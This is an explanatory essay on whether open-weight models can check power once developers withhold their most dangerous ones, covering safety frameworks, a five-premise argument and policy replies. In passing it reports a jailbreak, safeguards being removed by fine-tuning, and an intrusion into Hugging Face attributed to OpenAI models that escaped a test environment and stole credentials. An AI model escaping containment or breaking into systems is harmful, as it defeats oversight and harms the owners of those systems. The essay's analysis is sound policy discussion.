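# Whether open-weight AI can check concentrated power once the most dangerous models are withheld

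## What open weights, safety frameworks and a counterweight to power are

Open-weight AI models are models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Supporters defend the practice partly on political grounds. They argue that a few companies control the strongest AI systems, that governments have power over those companies, and that freely available models give everyone else a counterweight to both. Most leading developers have also adopted safety frameworks, which are published policies for restricting a model once it becomes dangerous enough. A developer can rarely restrict a model this way and also publish its weights, so the models that would be the strongest check on power may be ones that nobody outside the company can download.

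### Weights and access

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a much shorter program that does arithmetic on them. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing.

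Developers share models to different degrees. Some keep a model entirely inside the company. Others let customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some also let customers retrain a model through the API. In all these cases the model is closed, because the developer keeps the weights. A model is properly "open source" only if its training code and data are public as well as its weights, and its licence restricts users very little. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licences are restrictive and Meta kept the training code private. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited.

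A withheld model is one whose weights its developer keeps private, but it may still be widely used. In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A developer may also keep a model for its own staff to write code or do AI research, which is called internal deployment. These arrangements affect the distribution of power very differently. Customers of a hosted model can use its abilities on the host's terms and collect its outputs to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation, while outsiders can do neither with a purely internal model.

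Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines and keep their data away from third parties. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to make it better at something like legal drafting or a minority language. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. They can then share copies of the weights, altered or not.

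The same freedom lets users remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters around them. Users who have the weights can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the filtering code, a risk that the NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Commerce Department, also describes. Users of closed models also get past safeguards by wording requests to trick the model ("jailbreaking"), but the host can watch for attempts and respond. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

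Developers have tried to build protection into the weights. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues say this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. They are still uncertain how well such methods work in the real world, because researchers have repeatedly disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

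Having a model's weights is not enough to make full use of it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed in an explainer from the Biden years that many people who could benefit from open models lack the computing power to run or adapt them at scale, and lack the data for fine-tuning. How much this matters depends on the model. Among the ten most downloaded text models on the sharing site Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. The smallest models run on a laptop, while the largest need racks of specialised chips. Most developers also withhold their training data and code, so people who download their models can change them but cannot rebuild them or learn from the weights alone how to make a successor. A large laboratory therefore has an advantage over a university with the same weights, because it can run many more copies and employs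 people who know how to train the next model.

### Why publication is final

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but cannot make anyone install it.

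A company that hosts a model can still switch it off or add safeguards after release. Anthropic released its two models on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 it received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, as it announced the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones. By the company's own figures, the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5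 was back online the next day.

A developer that had published the model's weights could not have switched the model off or put a new filter in front of every user, and it would have had no usage records to study. Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it would have such records. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the June order and discusses published weights, where developers lose control and export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

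Governments still have some control over access to published weights. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that ordinary companies and users download open models from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these services. Such a ban would make a dangerous model much harder to get, at least for people who obey the law, but would do little about offshore facilities or copies people already have.

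The June shutdown also shows why some people want weights to be public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access in an evening because of a letter from one government. Nobody could have taken away a model running on the users' own machines like that.

### Safety frameworks

Developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The documents differ in detail but follow much the same order.

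The developer first names the risks, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously to a dangerous degree. For each risk it sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon.

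The developer then evaluates the model using standard tests and "red teams", people whose job is to draw out its worst behaviour. Some developers set an alert level below the threshold to leave a margin for error. The margin has mattered, because in 2025 several companies said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

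When a model crosses a threshold, the company must meet certain requirements. Some concern deployment, such as filters, monitoring or customer identity checks. Others concern the security of the weights, since a thief who copied them could use the model without any safeguards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. The company then decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, hold it back or stop developing it. This scheme is usually called an "if-then commitment", because the company commits to taking certain measures if the model has certain capabilities.

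Few of these requirements mention open weights, but they strongly affect whether a developer can publish them. Filters, monitoring and customer checks run on the host's servers, so a downloaded model doesn't include them. A developer that has promised to keep these safeguards in place above a threshold has in effect promised not to publish a model's weights unless it can show that the model stays below the threshold even after tampering. OpenAI tried to show this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. It fine-tuned versions of them for harmful use and reported that even these did not reach the "high" level in its framework.

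Another way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to those that already exist. Anthropic used this reasoning when it objected to the June order, pointing out that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws. The approach can justify publishing a powerful model if equally powerful ones are already out. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable when measured against the last, can add up to a large one.

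It is unclear how well the frameworks work. Companies write their own, there is no standard outside audit, and outsiders have no established way to check a developer's judgment of acceptable risk before a release.

### The counterweight claim and decisive advantage

The simplest form of the counterweight claim is that if many people and organisations hold comparable models, none of them can dominate the others. The most familiar version is about markets. The NTIA's report on open models listed among their benefits that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". CSET also listed a lower risk of concentrated power in the AI industry as a potential benefit, but treated the size of the effect as a question for further research.

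The political version is the stronger claim that widely available models would limit what a company or a state could do to people with its own AI. If a government used AI to break into computers, for instance, defenders could use their own models to find and repair the same flaws. This requires that people have models close to the attacker's in ability and enough computing power to run them, and that a roughly equal model is good enough for defence in the task at hand.

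It is hard to say how close open models must be to the best closed ones to serve as a counterweight. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, which put open models less than a year behind, cites security researchers who think that companies patching their software with closed models may still have an edge over attackers using open ones. The gap protects people in that case, but it would work against them if the attackers had the better model.

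At the extreme, the political version is supposed to prevent a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the idea in 2014, and *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, defines it as a superiority that would allow "complete world domination". A somewhat smaller lead is enough to raise the question of concentrated power, provided its holder could override all rivals and the institutions meant to restrain it, such as courts, legislatures and armies.

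Market dominance is a much smaller advantage. A company can have nearly all the customers in its industry and still pay its taxes, lose lawsuits and obey regulators. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It also thought the government's order rested on a misunderstanding, but it obeyed within hours, so whatever lead it had was not decisive.

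According to the EA Forum entry, a decisive advantage is relative to the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The advantage can therefore shrink when other people get a similar model, even if the holder's own model stays the same, and this is the reasoning behind the counterweight claim. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to withstand future attacks. A group that could do terrible harm with a model might be far from able to govern anyone with it.

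### The position in late 2026

The strongest AI models available to the public are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. Chinese models also made up the majority of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models. That finding comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, as covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

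Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka cautions that they may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with private models. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is therefore larger than the published figures, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

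## The argument that open weights stop checking power where it matters most

Critics of restricted access to AI have argued for years that withholding a model gives power to whoever keeps it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a full model is far more powerful than any "ensured safe" service built on it. Companies with the raw models would therefore have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. Anthropic's Mythos revived the argument in 2026. The Stimson Center, an American policy institute, warned in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that gated releases and export controls could consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski objected in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk,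 not a solution* (2026) that an institution controlling access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor.

All three were criticising restrictions. But if developers are going to withhold their most dangerous models anyway, then by the same reasoning the public would lack the kind of open models it needed to check those developers.

### Five premises

The argument for that consequence has five premises:

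1. Open weights check the holders of the strongest models only if open models come close to those models in ability.
2. The capabilities that give a decisive advantage arrive at the same time as the dangerous capabilities that trigger release thresholds, or later.
3. The leading developers will withhold the weights of models that cross those thresholds.
4. No other developer able to build such a model will publish one.
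5. Nothing else closes the gap in ability before the holder can use its advantage.

The conclusion is that open weights will not check anyone who has a decisive advantage. Suppose a company builds a model that gives it such an advantage. By premise 2, the model has already crossed a release threshold, so the company withholds the weights, and its main rivals withhold theirs. Nobody else publishes a model as strong, and no leak, theft or distillation closes the gap in time, so the public has only weaker open models. Open models check power only when they are close to the best, so they do not check this company.

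A model just below the threshold for withholding may be almost as good as one just above it, and so might still serve as a check. The argument holds only if the best published model ends up well behind the one that gives the advantage, or if even a small gap prevents it from serving as a check.

This version of the argument combines points from several sources. The computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph E. Gonzalez come closest to making all of it in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026). They doubt that regulators would accept open models at the frontier, because nobody can enforce safeguards on published weights and the US government was already restricting Mythos-class models that did have safeguards. They add that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave the consolidation of power unresolved. They do not ask whether the capabilities that cross misuse thresholds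 are the same ones that give power, and they leave geopolitics, including the question of foreign developers, for another post.

The prediction that developers will stop publishing has a clearer source in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thought that publishing models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would probably do more good than harm, even if it caused around 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt was against publishing more capable models, those that could speed up AI research significantly (perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster) or copy themselves and survive on their own. Greenblatt guessed it was "somewhat unlikely" that large AI companies or governments would want to keep publishing models that capable. This was one researcher's guess, made in passing to explain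 why campaigners needn't spend much effort on preventing such releases.

### Fixed and rising ceilings

To see how the gap between open and closed models would develop, suppose a single score measures how capable a model is. The best closed model gains 10 points a quarter, and open developers match each closed model two quarters later, so open models are always 20 points behind. Now suppose every developer refuses to publish the weights of any model that scores above 60.

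| Quarter | Best closed model | Best open model, no ceiling | Gap | Best open model, ceiling at 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 50 |

The ceiling has no effect for the first two quarters, because open models are still below it. After that, they stay at 60 while the frontier keeps rising. The gap is 40 points when the frontier reaches 100, and it grows by another 10 every quarter.

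The delay affects how much the argument depends on premise 2. If a score of 70 were enough for a decisive advantage, open models would be 20 points behind when somebody first reached it, the same as without a ceiling. If the holder were unchecked, it would be because of the ordinary lag. If the advantage took a score of 100, the ceiling would have doubled the gap to 40 points by then. Withholding therefore matters most to the argument if decisive capabilities arrive well after the release thresholds.

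If the ceiling instead rises with the frontier, at 10 points a quarter, open models stay 20 points behind indefinitely and stand at 80 when the frontier reaches 100. If it rises by only 5 points a quarter once open models reach it, the gap grows half as fast as it would under a fixed ceiling, to 30 points when the frontier reaches 100.

Actual release decisions and proposals limit open weights either by comparison with other models or by what the model itself can do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, which included OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later. A developer that keeps using that test can publish stronger models every year. Judging each release by its marginal risk, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends, can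 also allow stronger releases as other models improve. By contrast, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes to keep the lower tiers open and never release the weights of top-tier systems. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) calls open models a public good when they "don't have dangerous capabilities", which also sets the limit by capability alone.

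There is good reason to prefer a fixed limit for some dangers. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen becomes safer to publish if defences improve, not because a company elsewhere has a better model. Greenblatt expected that much better biodefence could eventually remove the risk. The limit would rise in steps as the world prepared, but might still lag far behind the frontier.

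The single score also obscures differences between skills. Developers set thresholds for particular capabilities, so they could filter material on one dangerous skill out of the training data and publish the resulting model. In July 2026, the programmer and blogger antirez expected such a model to remain useful for many other purposes. It might be far behind the frontier in virology but level with it in software. Whether it could check a powerful company or state would depend on which skills had given that company or state its advantage.

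### What the replies attack

Some benefits of open weights remain even when open models are far behind the best models, which counts against premise 1, the claim that open models must be close to the best. An industry letter of July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, credits open weights with lowering costs and keeping customers from being locked into one provider. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up* (June 2026), compares open models to generic drugs, which are always a step behind but still push pharmaceutical companies to cut the price of existing treatments and work on newer ones. But a company with thin profit margins could still use its best model to overpower its rivals, so these examples give little support to the claim that open weights can check political power. A defender of that claim would have to show that protecting people takes less capable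 AI than attacking them, or that many weaker models can make up for one strong one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in August 2026 that open weights "help some" against the concentration of power but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power towards whoever has the most computing power. Those are largely the same frontier laboratories, plus perhaps the hardware makers. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) similarly argues that other laboratories cannot use open models to improve AI the way the leaders might, because training and experiments take so much computing power. (danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models, and Amodei's company sells closed ones.) If they are right, open weights would be a poor check on power even if every developer published everything, and withholding would not be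 the main reason.

Premise 2 links the harm that outsiders could do with a model to the power its holder could gain from it, but a model could offer one without the other. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, names weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence as areas critical for seizing power. Safety frameworks don't usually cover strategic planning, so a developer might build a superb planner that stayed below every threshold, and publish it. The premise fits hacking better, since the reason for withholding one model, Mythos, was also a reason to worry about who held it. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for public release, and *mythos and ai enabled coups* (2026) argues that it makes some coups more plausible because a smaller group could cause targeted disruption.

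Much of the support for premise 3 is about what developers should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, but developers may still release them. Critics have said that forecasters assume these models will be withheld. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* (2025) complained that widely read scenarios of rapid AI progress left almost everything to one or two closed laboratories, even though companies such as Meta were "extremely ideologically committed" to open release. Meta is no longer a good example. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (May 2026) quotes the company's judgment that its new model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

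Meta may have had other reasons. Alderson notes that Meta released no weights for its Muse Spark models and that Alibaba increasingly offers new models first, or only, through its API. Alderson also points out that models are expensive to train and that the companies behind them aim to make money. A company that withholds weights for profit leaves the same gap as one that withholds them for safety. It may also resume publishing when its interests change, which makes premise 3 less secure as a prediction.

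Premise 4 fails if even one company or government that can build a model at the decisive level chooses to publish it. Greenblatt noted that a company might publish very capable models to "commoditize the complement". A business that sells chips, for example, gains if the models that run on them are free. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), expects that politicians won't act in advance, but will panic and ban open weights after the first serious AI-assisted hack or attack. A ban would bind only the developers within its reach, so Alexander's prediction supports premise 4 only if every country with a capable developer reacts in the same way.

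A steady supply of open foreign models would not refute the premise that the most dangerous models are withheld, because a country can publish many good models and withhold its best. Anthropic raised the possibility that the most dangerous Chinese model is one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry.

antirez disputed premise 5, arguing that a withheld model is only a few terabytes of data and that one person with access could leak it. A public leak of a decisive model would create an open copy. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would help less, since it would create a second powerful holder without giving anyone else access.

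Other replies dispute none of the five premises but deny that the conclusion is so serious, because whoever holds the withheld models could be restrained by other means. Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions that work at the frontier and have secure access to models, without general publication. Amodei compares fair institutional processes to courts, which can protect vulnerable people from the powerful. Neither proposal would bring open models closer to the frontier, so both bear on what to do if the argument is sound. By contrast, a 2024 essay published by the British policy institute Chatham House held that concentration of power "can only be mitigated" by decentralising access to AI. If that is right, people would have no protection once open weights failed.

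### Strong and weak forms

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that once somebody has a decisive advantage, open models can do nothing to restrain them and never will. The weak version is that open models still impose some restraint, but it is weaker than before or comes late.

The strong form of the argument depends heavily on what the holder does with the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that the holder of a superintelligent system could use it to forcibly stop all other AI programmes. Open developers six months behind would then never catch up, even if they intended to publish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise includes the ability to sustain the position indefinitely in its definition of a decisive strategic advantage, but adds that such capabilities are speculative. If the holder could not stop its rivals,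 the check from open weights would only be delayed.

The length of that delay depends on how many ways others can get a similar model. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) assigns a success rate to each route to an adequate substitute (independent development, theft, leaks, distillation or a rival's release). If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the rates add up to a total λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). For ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain and protect software, Commey uses an illustrative total rate of 0.70 per year. That gives an average wait of about 1.4 years, with a 30% chance of a substitute within six months and 50% within a year.

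Suppose, again for illustration, that releases by rival developers account for 0.40 of that 0.70. If those releases stopped, as premise 4 predicts, the average wait would rise to about 3.3 years and the chance of a substitute within a year would fall to about 26%. The weak form requires only a fall of this kind. The strong form requires the chance of a substitute to be close to zero over whatever period the holder needs to make its position permanent.

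Commey also shows why withholding may delay ordinary defenders more than well-funded adversaries, who often have routes to access that defenders lack. In the illustrative figures, these adversaries wait only about 1.05 years on average. Withholding could then leave the public behind several powerful groups at once. However, Commey cautions that this doesn't make publication the better policy, since publication also helps casual wrongdoers and can't be reversed.

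The weak form is much easier to defend, because open models already trail closed ones. Alexander puts the gap at about six months and finds it reassuring, because aligned closed models would have that time to warn people and prepare before equally capable open models arrived. But during those months, whoever controlled the closed models would also face no open model as capable as theirs.

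## The case for publishing weights at the frontier

In August 2025 Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers that American companies were starting to limit open releases to models behind the frontier, without announcing such a limit. OpenAI had published gpt-oss when it had a stronger closed model ready. Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models closed. Brooks wanted developers to be free to publish frontier models by default, and anyone seeking to stop them to show good evidence of danger first.

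### The burden of proof

An estimate of risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. Brooks also considered how much confidence people can place in those two estimates, and thought it was low. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had found experts divided over the chance of losing control of AI, and could not determine whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders. Brooks thought such shaky estimates should not keep a general-purpose technology from the public, particularly when others can also reduce the danger. Security companies can fix vulnerabilities, for example, and synthetic biology firms can control what they sell.

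Keeping the best models closed also has a drawback, which Brooks called "digital feudalism". Businesses and public agencies that come to depend on frontier models will have to rent them from a few companies and take those companies' promises about privacy on trust. Lawmakers can bring this about without banning open models. Several American states have tried to make frontier developers liable for what other people do with their models, often with exemptions for cheaper models. A developer that publishes its weights, and whose models become too expensive to qualify for the exemption, then faces liability for copies it can't control.

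Safety frameworks tend to put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks's standard would let a developer publish a model even if it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In those uncertain cases, Brooks does argue against a ceiling. But Brooks disclaimed any "absolutist commitment" to publishing everything, and would restrict a model that posed an unacceptable risk if no measure with fewer downsides could reduce that risk. If necessary, governments could also require outside evaluations before a release and a written record of the decision.

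The evidence has changed since Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within a year Anthropic had withheld Mythos, and the Stimson Center, which opposes restrictions on open models, accepted that Mythos had demonstrated autonomous AI hacking. A model like that might well fail Brooks's test.

### The letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). It had 25 signatories on the first day, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including NVIDIA, Meta, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but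 did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and disputed that open models necessarily favour defenders.

The letter came a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones. Policymakers in Washington had begun to talk about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

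The signatories argued that open weights spread the gains from AI by creating competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. Much of that benefit doesn't depend on the most capable models. The signatories themselves recommended saving frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

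The signatories' point about single points of failure has more to do with concentrated power. Closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. The June shutdown of Fable 5 is a good example, though the signatories didn't use it.

The letter's signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They named no capability that should stop a developer from publishing. SmarterX reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote when sharing the letter that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". His statement leaves open whether dangerous models should be among the open ones. Google and OpenAI could sign and still keep their own best models closed, because the signatories were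 addressing governments and promised nothing about their own releases. Even if governments did everything the letter asked, developers could still decide not to publish models above a certain level of capability.

The claim about defenders is harder to reconcile with a ceiling on which models are published. The signatories argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities. If the attackers are using a published model, defenders can download it too. But the attackers may have stolen a withheld model, or may be the company or government that holds it. Defenders can then match them only if someone publishes an equally capable model or the holder grants them access. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos for defensive work, but such an arrangement helps little against the holder itself. Taken literally, the claim supports publishing even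 very dangerous models, a conclusion the signatories did not draw.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, provides some evidence for this. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, stolen credentials and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) attributes the intrusion to two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment.

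A published model had therefore helped defenders deal with closed ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. But Hugging Face used it to analyse a break-in that had already succeeded, which may take less ability than preventing one. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused, and their developers could fix that by relaxing the safeguards for vetted defenders. Using GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials within Hugging Face's own systems, an advantage those developers could not so easily match. Hugging Face added that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode is a good reason to publish models like GLM-5.2, but a weak one for publishing something much more dangerous.

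### Who should decide

Konwinski objects to private companies making these decisions at all. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed requests on risky subjects to a weaker model and told the user. But if a request looked like an attempt at distillation, Anthropic switched models without telling the user. Researchers protested, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days after the launch. Konwinski thought the bad decision mattered less than Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide, and argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", however thoughtful and sincere the people running the leading laboratories may be.

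Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which stayed open because people chose to build protocols anyone could use. In Konwinski's view, medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly point out mistakes, and AI needs the same scrutiny from outside the companies. Konwinski proposes a research commons where scientists could use frontier-scale computing power and state-of-the-art models without joining a private laboratory.

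That remedy doesn't require anyone to publish dangerous weights. Konwinski takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". The commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, as Konwinski concedes, so its models would probably trail theirs even if it published them all.

If the complaint is that nobody authorised Anthropic to decide which models to withhold, a legislature could answer it by making the decision itself. That would be more legitimate, but the legislature might withhold exactly the same models, and the public would still not have the weights. The legislature's decision might also not be independent. Brookings warns that a market dominated by a few closed developers risks regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who oversee it.

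### Whether restriction works

Restrictions on open models may drive people to sources of AI that are harder to oversee. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this argument from the perspective of countries that cannot train a frontier model. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud services with GPUs, the chips used for AI, in only 30 countries. Gomes expects that without open models, the other countries will depend more heavily on foreign cloud companies, turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, or use AI through informal channels that nobody audits.

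Gomes's evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. In both cases people got round restrictions on products already on sale, which is much easier than obtaining a model whose weights have never left its developer. Gomes also observes that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and for less than $0.20, although a host can withdraw such a service.

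Gomes concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. As an alternative to restriction, Gomes wants AI chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that can prove what they are running. But any model trained with roughly as much computing power as current frontier models could then run only in verified copies, to prevent unauthorised replication. Such a model would not be open-weight in the ordinary sense. The secure processing that Gomes describes also does not yet extend to frontier-scale models.

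In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, one of the letter's signatories, questions how useful a closed developer's off switch is. Krikorian points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people critics of open weights worry about were never customers. They can use the open models already on Hugging Face. This objection is fair when published models already have the dangerous ability. When only a withheld model has it, an attacker must either steal the weights or gain access as a customer, which the developer can revoke.

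Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They think restriction can hold back dangerous models for a few months at most. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To hold back dangerous models for longer, governments would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and they would need greater powers as AI improved. Lasting restrictions would therefore give a great deal of power to the state that enforced them.

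Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in other software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at some of this work for years, and anyone can download them. They still became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested.

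If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the few months, the fourth premise of the argument that open weights fail at the top is doubtful, because some other developer will soon publish a comparable model. They oppose government bans on publication, but they don't argue that a developer ought to publish a dangerous model. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also admit that governments have done little about resilience, so many of the defences that would make publication safer are still missing.

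### Models past the danger line

Some prominent supporters of open models accept that there may be a limit. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert defended open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), written the week Anthropic announced Mythos. Lambert opposed a general ban and thought it untenable to rely on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure. But Lambert also called it a "total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to match closed ones, and accepted that hacking ability might be a red line beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey.

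Lambert did offer one reason to worry less about publishing a model as large as Mythos. By a rough estimate, running it might take about 100 high-end chips at $10,000 a day, so most would-be hackers could not use it. That cost would also exclude most of the public, which makes such a release a weaker check on power unless universities, companies or smaller governments run the model on other people's behalf.

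Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, has accepted a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI list the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights. But they want evaluations to trigger action at lower levels of capability when a developer plans to publish the weights, because a host's safeguards can reduce some of the risk from a closed model. A developer following this advice might have to withhold a model's weights even when a competitor could still sell access to an equally capable closed model.

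*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if open from models that might concentrate a great deal of power if closed. A model that gave its holder a decisive advantage could easily do both. The July signatories, Brooks, and Konwinski all warn about concentrated power, but none explains what a developer should do with such a model.

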